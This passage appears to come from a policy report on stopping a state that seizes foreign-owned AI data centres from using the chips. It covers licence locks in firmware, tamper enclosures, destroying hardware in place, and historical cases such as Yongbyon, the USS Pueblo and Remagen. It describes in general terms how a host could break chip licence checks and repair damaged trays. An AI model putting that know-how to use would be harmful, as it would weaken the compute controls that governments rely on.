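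Nobody can add circuits to a finished chip, so an accelerator made without a licence check can get one only through new firmware or through a separate device that controls its power or data connections. A host can remove a separate device unless something protects it. New firmware is useful only if the chip blocks unsigned firmware and prevents a return to older versions, which have no licence check. Chips that lack either safeguard cannot be retrofitted securely. Nor can chips whose manufacturer will not cooperate, such as those a host makes for itself, or smuggled chips that nobody can find.

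### What months of possession do to a lock

Electronic locks work best against people who can only reach them over a network. A host that has seized a cluster can open the machines, measure what the chips do while they check a licence, disturb them at that moment and examine their circuits under a microscope. It can ruin hundreds of accelerators in experiments and still have almost the whole site. Its only deadline is the response of other states. A capable laboratory will probably find some weakness if it has enough time.

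How much this helps the host depends on whether the attack works on every chip at once. A firmware flaw might let the host unlock the whole site within days. An attack that needs delicate work on each chip is slower. If each accelerator took eight hours, fifty specialists working ten-hour days would need 83 days to unlock 12,900 H100-equivalents, or about 5,200 accelerators. But the host needs only about 52 accelerators to pass 10<sup>24</sup> operations in 90 days, and the team could unlock that many in a day.

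A host may also do this work in advance. It can buy a few chips of the same model, or borrow some from a site it already hosts, and practise for years. Forethought warns that a state planning to defect could secretly disable the shutdown mechanisms before anyone suspected it. An electronic lock might therefore delay one host for months and another hardly at all, and outsiders might not know which delay to expect.

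Tamper-responding enclosures make physical attacks harder. A typical design surrounds the electronics with a mesh of very fine wires and other sensors. If someone drills, cuts or opens the enclosure, a circuit with its own battery erases the secret keys inside. The chip can then no longer prove its identity or obtain a licence. Each failed attempt leaves the host with one fewer usable chip, so it can no longer experiment freely. The owner can restore the chip by installing new keys under supervision, provided nothing else is damaged.

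Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III*, doubt that existing commercial protections are good enough for this purpose. The designers of these protections had weaker attackers in mind and worked under pressure to release new chips quickly. Buyers are also poorly placed to judge security. Physical defences are a particular problem because engineers cannot prove them correct, as they sometimes can with software. AI racks are also hard to enclose securely because coolant hoses, power and thousands of data connections must pass through the enclosure.

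Rival states would also have to trust the lock, and a state will not want its chips to depend on a design that might contain another state's hidden back door. Aarne and Petrie suggest that each side could build the enclosure for the other's chips, so that both have a reason to make it strong. They think this would not work for the processor that checks licences, because its designer could hide a flaw and later use it to restrict the other side's chips. They propose using two processors for this job, one from each side, that must agree on every output. Using two might raise the cost of the security equipment from 5 per cent of the chip's cost to 10 per cent.

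The table below compares the options at the example site for a host that has not prepared. The figures for licences are guesses about attackers' skill and have much less support than the other figures.

| Measure | Owner restores it in | Host gets round it in | Restart time | Added delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power cut | hours | hours to days | 35 days | none |
| Control equipment locked | hours | 1–2 weeks | 35 days | none |
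| Control equipment removed | 3–4 days | 2–4 weeks | 35–42 days | 0–7 days |
| Firmware erased | 1–2 days | 2–6 weeks | 42–63 days | 7–28 days |
| Expiring licence in firmware | minutes | 1–3 months | 44–104 days | 9–69 days |
| Expiring licence in a hardened chip and enclosure | minutes | 6 months or more | over 190 days | over 150 days |

Only the hardened licence clearly provides the 43 to 70 days of added delay the site needs, but nobody can buy one yet. A firmware licence might be enough against a host with little experience of attacking chips.

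### North Korea's disabled reactor site

The best-documented attempt to disable a sensitive site without destroying it took place at Yongbyon, where North Korea made plutonium for weapons. A 1994 agreement had only frozen the site, and North Korea maintained the reactor throughout, so it could restart it within months of expelling inspectors in December 2002. American officials wanted to avoid a repeat. *Disabling DPRK Nuclear Facilities* (Albright and Brannan, 2007) reports that these officials developed the idea of "disablement", which meant agreed steps that would make a restart slow but not impossible.

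The two sides disagreed about how slow a restart should be. American officials first suggested destructive options, some of them effectively permanent, while the North Koreans wanted only temporary ones. By September 2007 the Americans had given up permanent disablement as a short-term goal. World Nuclear News reported that their chief negotiator, Christopher Hill, wanted the facilities stripped far enough that a restart would take at least a year.

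North Korea shut the site down in July 2007, and its workers began disabling it that autumn under American supervision. Hecker (2008), in *Report of Visit to the Democratic People's Republic of North Korea (DPRK)*, lists the twelve steps they agreed to take. Siegfried Hecker, an American nuclear scientist, toured the site in February 2008, when they had finished ten:

- **Fuel plant:** they removed and stored the dissolving tanks, furnaces and lathes, and put nearly five tonnes of uranium powder in monitored storage.
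- **Reactor:** they cut out sections of cooling pipe and stripped the wooden interior of the cooling tower. They were still unloading 8,000 fuel rods, after which they were to remove the motors that move the control rods.
- **Reprocessing plant:** they cut two of the four steam lines and removed the crane and the drive mechanisms that brought in spent fuel and cut it open.

Hecker thought that North Korea would need six to 12 months to restart everything at that point. His estimate was 12 to 18 months if the workers finished unloading the fuel and North Korea gave up the use of its fresh fuel rods. It never agreed to the second condition. Bending the rods would have added several months to a restart, and selling them would have added about a year. Hecker noted that all the removed equipment was in storage and that North Korea had kept a "hedge" in case the agreement failed.

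North Korea used the pace of the work as leverage. It slowed the unloading from 80 rods a day to 30 when it thought the other parties were late in meeting their commitments. In June 2008 it blew up the cooling tower in front of television cameras, but in September it took equipment at the reprocessing plant out of storage and threatened to restart. It put the equipment back that autumn, after the United States agreed to remove North Korea from its list of state sponsors of terrorism.

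In April 2009 North Korea expelled the inspectors for good and announced that reprocessing had resumed. It later said it had processed all 8,000 rods by the end of August. According to an analysis from Harvard's Belfer Center, the early announcements were doubtful because air samples and satellite images gave no sign that the plant was operating. If the final claim is true, North Korea reversed the disablement and finished reprocessing the rods within five months.

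The reactor stayed off for another four years, apparently by choice. In early April 2013 North Korea announced that it would restart the reactor, and Olli Heinonen, a former senior inspector, told VOA that this would take four to six months. 38 North's *North Korea Restarting Its 5 MW Reactor* (2013) reports that a satellite photographed steam rising from the generator building on 31 August, nearly five months after the announcement. DW's *N Korea reactor may be operational* (2014) reports that international inspectors also saw signs of operation from late August but couldn't confirm it because they had no access.

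The North Koreans got around the loss of the cooling tower by connecting the reactor to a new pump house, which cooled it with river water. The site's chief engineer had told Hecker that rebuilding the tower's interior alone would take a year. A host might similarly run a cluster without its original pumps.

Five months is well short of the year Hill wanted. The comparison is not quite fair, because the workers never finished the disablement, and North Korea had four years without inspectors before the announcement, during which it could have made fuel or repaired equipment. But a government planning a seizure could prepare in the same way.

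Fuel was probably the strongest constraint. Once the used rods were in a cooling pond, putting them back in the reactor would have been extremely difficult, and North Korea had less than a quarter of a load ready to replace them. The nearest equivalent at an AI site is a licence, which the chips use up and the host cannot make. North Korea eventually supplied its own fuel because it still had the unused rods and the machines to make more. A licensing scheme would have the same weakness if the host held a copy of the signing key or a stock of chips that run without a licence.

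### Whether reversibility is an advantage

A false alarm costs much less if the hardware can be restored. The chips at the example site cost about $3 billion, and if they last five years, each idle day wastes roughly $1.6 million of their value. A false alarm that stopped the site for two weeks would waste about $23 million, less than 1 per cent of the loss from destroying the chips. Both cases would also involve other damage, such as customers losing a service they depend on.

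Being able to restore the hardware also affects how soon governments would act, since they will rarely be certain at first that a seizure is under way. Suspending licences destroys nothing, and the parties can reverse it the next morning if there turns out to be an innocent explanation. The host would then lose time while the others were still arguing. It would also have a reason to back down, since its data centres would work again if it did.

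But anything that makes restoration easier for the owner also leaves the host less to repair. Because the hardware is intact, the host needs only the missing key, file or part. It can look for a flaw, put pressure on staff who know the procedures, or bargain for restoration while its laboratories try to break the lock. North Korea insisted on reversible steps because they could be undone, and other parties should distrust such steps for much the same reason.

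Disabling hardware reversibly is therefore safest when restoring it requires something the host cannot reach or copy, such as a signing key kept abroad rather than locked cabinets or files on site. As with stored parts, a state that hosts its own clusters might have to entrust the key to a rival, which could stop the machines during an unrelated dispute. Even a well-guarded key helps only as long as the chips resist attack. If other states can see the host breaking the lock, they still have time to damage the hardware permanently, but after a seizure they may have no inspectors left on site to alert them.

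## Preparing to destroy hardware in place

Destruction in place means making hardware permanently unusable where it stands. This avoids the main weakness of disablement, which is that a key or file can reverse it. The owner's staff could destroy the hardware as the host moves to seize the site, equipment fitted in advance could do it on command, or another state could attack the site from outside. None of these methods is likely to ruin every chip, and the host will try to repair the rest.

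### What has to be destroyed

The best measure of success is the surviving fraction, the share of the site's accelerators that the host can use before other states respond, including any it repairs. At the example 100-megawatt site, about 13 per cent of the accelerators could finish a run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations in 90 days, so destruction has to leave fewer than that. Keeping the host under the MIRI draft's limit of 10<sup>24</sup> operations is far harder, because 13 undamaged compute trays out of 9,900 could exceed it in 90 days, and nobody could count on destruction to leave fewer than 13.

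Damage to the building is a poor guide to what fraction of the chips survives. A collapsed roof or a burnt-out transformer stops the cluster at once and looks decisive from the air, but the chips in their metal trays may be unharmed. By the earlier estimates, the host could improvise cooling and partial power within six weeks. It could also move the trays. About 1,300 trays, or 13 per cent of the site, weigh about 39 tonnes. Two large lorries could carry them, and the host would need only 72 of the 550 racks to hold them.

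Data centres have recently become targets in war. On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon Web Services sites in the Middle East. According to Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026), the company confirmed structural damage, interrupted power and further water damage from the buildings' own fire suppression systems. Brookings does not report the figures a designer would most want, which are how many servers survived and how long the repairs took.

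Brookings also notes that losing the cooling, transformers or generators can take a large cluster offline. That is enough to interrupt a service, but it would delay a host that has seized the accelerators by only the few weeks that repairs take. Repeated attacks could delay the host longer. Brookings doubts that reinforced buildings and air defences reliably protect a data centre against sustained swarms of cheap drones, and a host defending a seized site would have the same difficulty. But the host would probably start moving trays out after the first attack.

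### Methods of destruction

The table compares the main types of method. The ratings are estimates based on the general properties of electronics, because nobody has published tests on AI racks.

| Method | Speed | Completeness | Danger to people | Checking afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electrical | seconds, if fitted in advance | uncertain | moderate (shock, fire) | hard, since a dead chip can look normal |
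| Mechanical | minutes per tray by hand | high for each chip broken | low to moderate | easy, by eye |
| Thermal | minutes to hours | uneven | high (fire, toxic smoke) | moderate |
| Chemical | minutes to hours | uneven | high (burns, fumes) | moderate |
| Water | minutes | low | low if the power is off | hard, since wet boards may recover |
| Explosive demolition | seconds | uneven | very high, even before a seizure | easy for the building, hard for the chips |

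Electrical methods are the only ones that could plausibly reach every tray within seconds without wrecking the building, but nobody can tell by looking whether they worked. Power equipment contains circuits that protect electronics from faults, so some chips might survive. Someone would have to test the chips to find out, and after a seizure only people working for the host could do that.

Mechanical destruction suits the orderly disposal of old hardware because inspectors can see and count the broken chips, but a person or machine needs some minutes to destroy each tray.

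Heat and water destroy equipment less reliably than one might expect. Manufacturers solder accelerators to their boards in ovens, so the chips tolerate temperatures that melt cables and connectors. A fire that guts a rack could therefore leave some of the chips working. Water mainly harms electronics while the power is on, and technicians can often clean and dry a board that was switched off in time.

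Explosive demolition is probably the worst method for this purpose. The blast may flatten a hall but leave chips intact in the rubble. Technicians would also have to work beside the charges every day for years, and an accidental detonation could kill people and destroy the site. A designer might do better to combine a fast electrical method with mechanical destruction of whatever survives.

### How much time the work takes

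Official rules for destroying secret equipment have tended to be written for situations with plenty of time. The EP-3 Cryptologic Assessment Team (2001), in *10th Anniversary Edition EP 3 Damage Assessment*, examined the rules in force when China gained possession of an American surveillance aircraft. A US National Security Agency (NSA) manual gave thorough procedures for wiping electronic media and destroying them at the end of their service lives, but none for emergencies. Another rule allowed any emergency method that made the material unusable, but did not suggest one.

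Orderly destruction of the hardware at an AI site would take days. Suppose 50 people each take half an hour per compute tray to pull it out, break every board and record the result. They would finish the example site in 99 hours, or about four days of continuous work. A surprise seizure might leave them 45 minutes, enough for 75 trays, which is less than 1 per cent of the site's total.

If the same 50 people have more warning, what they break first matters a great deal. The estimates below assume that they have nine hours and that breaking only the accelerators in a tray, or the main parts of a switch tray, takes five minutes.

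| What the crew breaks | Amount broken in nine hours | Time for a run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations on what is left |
|---|---|---|
| Everything in each compute tray | 900 trays (9%) | 13 days |
| Only the accelerators | 5,400 trays (55%) | 26 days |
| Only the switch trays inside racks | all 5,000 | 41 days |

Breaking only the accelerators doubles the time a training run takes. Breaking the switch trays instead delays it even more, because there are half as many to break. But the host could still run finished models without the switch trays, so if it may already have a capable model, the crew should break the accelerators.

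In 45 minutes the crew could break only 450 trays of either kind. People alone are therefore too slow to stop a sudden seizure, so equipment fitted in advance has to act on every tray at once. If the equipment missed 3 per cent of the compute trays, or about 300, the crew could break those in half an hour, provided they could find them. The crew would also have to destroy the spare trays in the storeroom.

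### The capture of the USS Pueblo

North Korea captured the American intelligence ship USS Pueblo on 23 January 1968. According to the NSA's *Cryptographic Damage Assessment*, the crew had 30 to 45 minutes to destroy the encryption machines on board. They spent 15 to 20 minutes smashing one machine and its rotors, and damaged it badly. On most of the others, they hammered the components off the circuit boards and let the pieces fall to the deck. They had no time to destroy the spare parts kits, some of which lay under the desk where an operator was still in contact with a base in Japan.

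Conditions on the ship slowed the destruction. The code room was too cramped to swing a sledgehammer. Burning papers indoors filled the compartment with smoke, so the men moved to the open deck, where North Korean gunfire mortally wounded one man and injured several others. After that, the men almost stopped burning and tearing documents, although the North Koreans did not board for another half-hour. Civilian technicians at a data centre are unlikely to do better under fire.

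Station HYPO's *The Cost of Capture* (2025) quotes an NSA estimate that the capture compromised up to 80 per cent of the 539 classified documents and pieces of equipment on board. The crew had destroyed only 5 per cent of the electronic gear "beyond repair or usefulness". The NSA thought it highly probable that North Korea could build working machines from the surviving boards and untouched spares. It also estimated that questioning the ship's technicians saved the North Koreans three to six months of analysis. A host that detained a data centre's engineers would gain similar help with repairs.

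The Soviet Union may have been able to use the equipment very soon. Within days, a North Korean aircraft flew almost 800 pounds of cargo to Moscow, and American officials suspected it came from the ship, according to the National Security Archive. The National Security Agency was reassured by the belief that the machines were useless without the secret keys, but it did not know that the Walker spy ring was supplying those keys to the Soviets.

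The NSA blamed the amount of unnecessary material on board and the lack of drills. The ship carried four machines that it had no keys to operate, along with codes the crew should already have destroyed. The NSA concluded that the damage would have been negligible without these failings. That seems optimistic, since the Navy had ordered the ship to carry the repair kits that nobody destroyed.

### The aircraft on Hainan

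On 1 April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American EP-3 surveillance aircraft off Hainan Island. The damaged aircraft landed at a Chinese airfield 29 minutes later, and its 24 crew members left it about 26 minutes after that. Only one of them had practised emergency destruction in flight, and eight had no training in it. Their main tool for destruction was a blunt hatchet meant for cutting a way out of the aircraft.

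The crew mostly smashed what was easiest to reach. They wrecked screens and controls but left the more important tuners and signal processors behind them undamaged. They attacked three laptops with the hatchet and probably destroyed one hard drive. They threw one of the other two laptops into the sea and left the last on board. Someone used the metal box of code material as a hammer until it burst open, and the crew lost time picking up the contents. Cutting the power to a satellite radio erased the frequencies it needed, so an officer had to recall the right one from memory before the crew could report from the ground.

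Some of the crew did not know that the pilot intended to land. They expected to come down at sea, so they packed secret documents into a cabinet that would sink with the aircraft. The assessment team concluded that the crew had had time to throw everything sensitive out of the aircraft, and called their overall performance in protecting secret material poor. The censored report that CBS News described found no fault with the crew, but it also recommended regular drills.

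China removed the secret equipment and let the aircraft leave only in pieces, according to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *EP-3 Collision, Crew Detainment, Release, and Homecoming*. It is unclear how soon China used what it found. By July 2001 the United States had not detected any resulting change in Chinese or other foreign communications.

The captured encryption devices were of little use because their designers had assumed that an enemy would eventually capture some. The United States replaced almost all the keys within 15 hours of the landing, according to the summary in The Intercept's *10th Anniversary Edition EP-3 Damage Assessment* (2017). The assessment team wanted designers to make the same assumption about other secret equipment, and to rely more on encryption and rapid erasure than on smashing it with axes.

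That advice suits model weights but not accelerators, because the host wants the machines themselves. Destruction does not have to reach every accelerator, though. A host that needs thousands would gain almost nothing from a single intact one, whereas one intact code machine could reveal how all the others worked.

### Repairing what is left

The surviving boards and spares on the Pueblo would have let North Korea build one working machine from several broken ones. Whoever seized an AI site could do the same on a much larger scale, because the site would have thousands of identical trays.

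Destroying the same irreplaceable part in every compute tray is much better than doing varied damage. Suppose that a tray needs six kinds of part, and that hurried destruction ruins a random half of each kind. Only one tray in 64 still has all six parts working, so the destruction looks like a success, but the host can get half of all the trays working again by swapping parts between them. If the crew had instead ruined every accelerator and nothing else, it would have broken a third as many parts, and swapping could not have repaired any trays.

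How much work salvage takes depends on where the damage is:

- **The rack or its pipes and cables:** the host slides the tray into another rack, which takes minutes.
- **Other parts of the tray:** it moves the boards that carry the accelerators to a sound tray, which might take an hour or two.
- **The board under the accelerator:** it has to unsolder the chip and fit it to a new board. Workshops in China already do this with gaming graphics cards. The work is delicate, some chips would fail, and the host would need a supply of compatible boards.
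- **The accelerator's silicon or its memory:** repair is practically impossible.

Both the trays that destruction misses and the chips that the host can repair count towards the total:

*surviving fraction = share missed + (share damaged × share of those that the host can repair)*

Some illustrative values for the example site are:

| Trays missed | Accelerators repairable in the damaged trays | Surviving fraction | Enough for 10<sup>26</sup> operations within 90 days? |
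|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 6% | No |
| 5% | 5% | 10% | No |
| 5% | 20% | 24% | Yes, just |
| 1% | 40% | 41% | Yes |

A method that reaches 99 per cent of the trays but mostly breaks boards is worse than one that reaches 95 per cent and cracks the chips. Planners should therefore doubt any claim that a method "destroys" a given share of the racks unless someone has taken damaged trays apart and tried to repair them.

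Salvage takes time, which helps the owner. With a surviving fraction of 24 per cent, the host has about 7,600 accelerators to repair. Repairing 200 a day would take 38 days, during which the host could also replace the software and test the first racks. The run would take another 48 days and end on day 86, just inside a 90-day response. At half that repair rate, the host would probably miss the deadline. This estimate depends heavily on the number of skilled technicians and on whether the building still has power and cooling.

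After three years of algorithmic progress, the tolerable fraction would probably fall to about 0.5 per cent, and every case in the table leaves far more than that. Destruction in place might then have to be combined with another measure, such as licences on the surviving chips.

### The refineries at Palembang

The closest historical match to a seized AI site may be a pair of oil refineries near Palembang, on Sumatra in the Dutch East Indies. Japan wanted to run the refineries rather than study them, to replace the oil that the United States, Britain and the Dutch government in exile had stopped selling it in 1941. On 14 February 1942 Japanese paratroops landed near the refineries and the local airfield, mainly to stop the defenders from destroying the refineries, according to Lone Sentry's *Japanese Attack*.

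The Dutch had spent two years preparing for the demolition, according to a newspaper report from that month in the New Zealand archive Papers Past. But the oil companies did not want to lose their property. De Vries writes in *The Battle for Oil in the Dutch East Indies* that under their influence the army planned only limited damage that would leave the main installation intact. The local commander also wanted to wait as long as possible. The order to demolish everything reached him in the middle of the night, after the attack had begun.

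At Pladjoe, the larger of the two refineries, the troops withdrew in a hurry and left the storage tanks and most of the plant undamaged. The Japanese put out a fire in the boilers, shut the valves and disarmed most of the explosive charges. At Soengei Gerong, just across a river, the defenders held out long enough to destroy 80 per cent of the refinery.

Even there, the delay lasted only months. De Vries reports that Japanese oil engineers had production running again after six months, and Hobbs (2000), in *Operation “Meridian”*, says only that it resumed by the end of 1942. According to a wartime estimate in History Commons, Japan obtained about 11 million barrels of crude oil from the East Indies in 1942 and would obtain about 55 million in 1943. Before the war, the islands had produced about 62 million barrels a year, based on the daily output given in *Oil & War*. Demolition and fighting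 across the whole colony thus seem to have deprived Japan of most of the islands' oil in 1942 but little of it in 1943.

According to a wartime planning paper in History Commons, the damaged refineries would take considerably longer to repair than new wells would take to drill, so Japan was likely to ship most of the new crude home and refine it there. Similarly, a host with damaged halls might send its surviving trays to data centres elsewhere in the country.

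Outsiders badly overestimated the destruction. The newspaper report said the paratroops had failed to capture the refineries and called the demolition the greatest act of deliberate destruction in history. According to *Oil & War*, the damage looked extensive at first, but closer inspection found much less. Governments watching smoke rise from a seized data centre could make the same mistake and call off a strike that is still necessary.

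A later attack had a more lasting effect. In January 1945 British carrier aircraft bombed both refineries. Engineers from the two companies that owned them had helped build models and plan the raids. Soengei Gerong produced nothing until the end of March. By the end of May the refineries together had recovered no more than 35 per cent of their earlier capacity, and Japan never restored full production, Hobbs reports. The comparison is not entirely fair, since Japan was by then losing the war and had fewer resources for repairs. Still, advice from people who knew which equipment mattered probably helped, and the engineers who run a cluster could list its most important equipment in advance.

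Hobbs adds that Pladjoe was harder to disable because its key equipment was widely spread and largely duplicated. An AI cluster is an extreme case of duplication because almost any rack can do the work of any other, so losing any single unit in the hall would not ruin the rest.

### The argument over Taiwan's chip plants

Since 2021 there has been a public debate about destroying TSMC's plants in Taiwan, which make most of the world's most advanced chips, to keep them from an invader. *Broken Nest* (McKinney and Harris, 2021), an article in the US Army War College's journal, proposed a way to deter a Chinese invasion without threatening a war between great powers. Taiwan would credibly threaten to destroy its own chip industry as soon as an invasion began (summarised in Data Center Dynamics, *Taiwan should adopt a broken nest policy and destroy TSMC*).

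Some prominent Americans have taken up similar ideas. According to 蕃新聞's *戰時會摧毀台積電的是美國？還是中共？* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, former national security adviser Robert O'Brien said that the United States and its allies would never let TSMC's plants fall into Chinese hands, but later insisted that only China would destroy TSMC. Elbridge Colby, then a former Pentagon official, repeatedly argued for disabling or destroying the plants if China invaded Taiwan.

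It may already be possible to disable chipmaking machines remotely without destroying them. In May 2024, Bloomberg reported that TSMC and ASML, the Dutch company that makes TSMC's most advanced machines, have ways to disable them. The South China Morning Post reprinted the report as *TSMC and ASML can remotely disable chip-making equipment*. When the Dutch government asked ASML about the danger of an invasion of Taiwan, the company reassured officials that it could disable the machines remotely, according to the Bangkok Post's *Taiwanese chip giant has invasion defence ready*. The Netherlands has also simulated an invasion. All of this comes from unnamed people, and nobody outside the companies has shown that the shutdown would still work if engineers had months to undo it.

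Critics have raised several objections to destroying the plants:

- **It may be unnecessary.** Taiwan's economics ministry and other experts argue that the plants depend so heavily on foreign supplies and stable power that they would stop soon after a war began. Evertiq's *ASML* adds that the machines need a small army of technicians, who would probably leave.
- **It would hurt the defender.** The National Interest's *Can America Prevent a Chinese Invasion of Taiwan?* points out that Taiwan needs chips for its own missiles, and favours an embargo on selling chips to China.
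- **It may not deter China.** Gatestone Institute's *Destroying Taiwan* argues that Xi Jinping would invade even if it cost him the whole chip industry.

The argument that chip plants would stop anyway does not apply well to AI sites. A chip plant consumes chemicals, gases and spare parts every day, while a cluster needs little besides electricity and cooling and could run for months on the parts already in the building. A shortage of technicians would slow the host, but the example restart time already allows for that.

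Destroying the hardware would also harm an owner under Plan A, since American data centres in Mongolia would be among the hardware that the United States most wanted if the deal collapsed. Once a host has taken them, however, the owner has already lost their use and can only decide whether to let the host use them.

Deterrence looks more promising for AI sites than for Taiwan. China's claim to Taiwan is much older than TSMC, so destroying TSMC's plants would not remove its reason to invade. A host that seizes a cluster mostly wants the accelerators, so it has much less reason to act if it expects to find them broken. But it would have good reason to attack the means of destroying them first, as Japan tried with its paratroops. The threat is credible only if the host doubts that it can reach the control room before someone orders the destruction.

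## Deciding who can trigger the measures and limiting accidents

Whoever decides when to suspend a licence or destroy a rack can fail to act during a real seizure, leaving the host with a working cluster, or can act when no seizure is taking place and stop or ruin hardware needlessly. Most safeguards against one mistake make the other more likely. For example, requiring a second signature restrains a hasty official, but it also gives the host another person to arrest, bribe or cut off.

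Suppose that three states each hold a key. In a false alarm, each has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly agreeing to act. In a real seizure, each has a 20 per cent chance of failing to agree in time, because it doubts the evidence, loses contact or does not want a confrontation. If they decide independently, these assumed figures give:

| Keys needed to act | Chance that a false alarm leads to action | Chance that a real seizure goes unanswered |
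|---|---|---|
| Any one of three | 14% | 1% |
| Any two of three | 0.7% | 10% |
| All three | 0.01% | 49% |

How well a two-of-three rule works depends on who holds the keys. If the host has one, it will refuse to use it, so the other two holders must both agree, and the measures are not triggered in 36 per cent of real seizures. If all three must agree, the host has a veto. If the MIRI draft's consensus rule for challenge inspections also applied to remote deactivation, the United States or China could block the deactivation of its own sites.

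The states may not decide independently either. If all three rely on the same intelligence and always reach the same conclusion, the two-of-three rule has the same error rates as a single key, 5 and 20 per cent.

### The Rhine bridges

In the last months of the Second World War, the German army needed its Rhine bridges for supplies and retreat but had to destroy them before the Allies could cross. It had fitted explosive charges to Cologne's Mülheim suspension bridge. At midday on 14 October 1944, a bomb set off the charges during an air raid and the bridge fell into the river, according to KuLaDig's *Mülheimer Brücke Köln* (2014), a German heritage record. Bombs that hit Cologne's bridges the following January mostly pierced the roadway, although two bridges collapsed that month. The charges may therefore have turned repairable damage at Mülheim into a total loss.

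The German high command then tightened its rules, according to *A Rhine Bridge at Remagen*, a chapter of the US Army's official history. Engineers could fit charges only when the front was within eight kilometres of a bridge, and could attach igniters only when demolition seemed unavoidable. The officer with tactical responsibility had to give written orders both to prepare the demolition and to fire the charges. The link between the accident and the rules is well supported. The official history attributes the rules to the accidental loss of "a bridge at Cologne", which Kamenir, in a popular account for Warfare History Network, names as the Mülheim bridge, though he dates the loss a day later.

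The rules made accidents less likely but also made it harder to carry out a demolition quickly. On 7 March 1945 American troops reached the railway bridge at Remagen, south of Bonn. Authority over the bridge had changed hands twice since the previous afternoon. The officer sent to tell the local commander, Captain Willi Bratge, about the first change had wandered into American positions. Major Hans Scheller arrived late that morning to take over, but he had become separated from the vehicle carrying his radio.

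Michler (1955), in *Die verhexte Brücke*, gives a detailed timeline:

- **11:52:** Bratge passes on the order to make the charges ready to fire.
- **13:00:** the charges are ready.
- **13:40:** a wounded sergeant reports that American tanks have reached the main road along the river.
- **14:50:** Bratge tells the engineer in charge, Captain Karl Friesenhahn, to blow up the bridge. Friesenhahn refuses, because Scheller has reserved that decision for himself.
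- **15:12:** a final test finds the firing circuit in order.
- **15:20:** Scheller gives the order, but the main charges do not fire.
- **15:40:** a backup charge, which a sergeant has lit by hand, lifts the bridge, but it drops back into place.
- **Shortly before 16:00:** the first Americans cross.

The engineers had asked for 600 kilograms of explosive for the backup charge and received 300 kilograms of a weaker type. When Friesenhahn later crossed the bridge as a prisoner, he saw that a tank shell had cut the main firing cable and left the ends almost a metre apart. The circuit had still worked at 15:12, so if he was right about the shell, the half-hour between Bratge's demand and Scheller's order probably saved the bridge for the Americans.

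The official history is more cautious, calling explanations of the failure speculative and not ruling out sabotage. The evidence fell into the river when the bridge later collapsed. Michler also relies heavily on the notes of Bratge, who had good reason to emphasise other people's delays.

The new rules were only partly responsible. The charges were ready more than two hours before Scheller's order, so neither the eight-kilometre limit nor the late fitting of igniters prevented the demolition. Paperwork caused some delay. According to the official history, Bratge waited while a lieutenant wrote down the order, and Friesenhahn at first insisted on having it in writing. But Scheller had his own reason to wait, because an artillery captain had told him that more guns were on their way to the bridge.

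Two days earlier, the general then in charge had a better arrangement with Bratge. If no order came from above, the officers at the bridge were to fire once the Americans reached either of two named points on the main road. The Americans had probably met that condition by 13:40. Scheller, who knew nothing of the earlier command arrangements, kept the decision for himself.

Almost 8,000 American soldiers crossed the bridge in the first 24 hours. The weakened bridge collapsed ten days later, killing 28 people working on it, but the Americans already had other crossings. A special court set up by Hitler had four officers shot over the bridge's capture, and Kamenir reports that Hitler had wanted scapegoats after Cologne too. People who expect punishment for acting too early or too late will want a superior's signature before they act. An agreement on AI sites should therefore protect custodians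 who follow agreed conditions in good faith, even when the alarm proves false.

### Four ways to hold the trigger

The trigger could belong to custodians at the site, to a single authority abroad, or to several states that must agree. Alternatively, the equipment could trigger the measures automatically when it loses contact with the outside. The table compares how these arrangements would probably perform in five situations.

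| Situation | On-site custodians | Remote authority | Joint consent of states | Automatic action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Communications failure | can still act | cannot act | cannot act | acts, even if the cause is innocent |
| Coup in the host state | can act unless soldiers reach them first | can act if the link survives | can act, but more slowly | acts only if contact stops |
| Coerced staff | may obey the host | little affected | little affected | fails if staff keep sending normal signals |
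| Cyberattack | safest if the controls are offline | attacker may block or forge an order | attacker must forge several approvals | attacker may cause a false trigger by cutting the link |
| Slow legal takeover | host may lawfully replace them | can act, but has no obvious moment to do so | states are likely to disagree | does nothing, because contact continues |

None of the four options works in every row. Joint consent offers the best protection against a rash or corrupt decision, including one that follows a coup in a state holding a key. But the host can cut the cables as soon as its soldiers arrive, and an order to destroy hardware then cannot reach the facility. Custodians can act without a cable, but the host can detain them. A hidden distress code, which looks like a normal report but warns the recipient that the sender is under duress, would help against coercion if the host did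 not know about it.

Automatic action avoids both problems but is prone to false triggers, and how prone depends on how long the equipment waits. Suppose that a site with backup links still loses all contact for over an hour four times a year, for over a day once in five years, and for over a week once in fifty years. For the example 100-megawatt site, if the host takes it over while it is running:

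| Waiting time before shutdown | False shutdowns | Work the host can do first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 4 a year | 3.6 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations |
| 1 day | 1 in 5 years | 8.6 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations |
| 1 week | 1 in 50 years | 6 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations |

A false alarm every five years may be tolerable if it only shuts down the machines and the owner can restore them within minutes, but not if it destroys the cluster. Automatic triggers are therefore suitable for measures that temporarily disable the machines, such as expiring licences, but destroying them also needs a human decision.

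The parties can separate the decision to use the measures from the act of triggering them. When they see signs of a coming seizure, two of three states could together arm the site for a limited period. While the site is armed, the equipment would trigger the measures automatically if it lost contact for an hour and detected a forced entry, so the host could not prevent destruction just by cutting the cables. If the site is armed for ten days a year, an hour-long outage would occur while it is armed about once in nine years. If one in 100 of those outages coincides with a false sign of forced entry, the chance of accidental destruction from this cause is about 0.1 per cent a year.

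This resembles the German rule on igniters and has the same drawback, that a surprise seizure will take the site intact if nobody has armed it. At Remagen, the engineers needed more than an hour to ready the charges, with the Americans already approaching.

A coup is harder to interpret than an invasion because the new rulers may promise to honour the agreement. The other parties could suspend the site's licences at once and renew them when inspectors confirm that they still have access. Destroying the hardware immediately would punish a government that might have honoured the agreement.

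Measures against a slow legal takeover need triggers comparable to the two named points on the road to Remagen. The parties could agree in advance on events that will prompt a review or suspension, such as the host demanding the administrators' passwords, refusing inspectors entry for 48 hours or taking over the choice of operating staff. A careful host would try to stay just short of each trigger, so the list should also limit how many smaller changes can accumulate.

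### How accidents could happen

**Injury and fire** are the most serious dangers, and they come mainly from measures that destroy hardware. Even a method meant to damage only chips could start a fire or give someone a shock. Staff need a reliable way to isolate nearby destruction equipment before they open a rack, and a warning before it goes off. A five-minute warning might be enough to clear a hall, but it would also give the host time to interfere.

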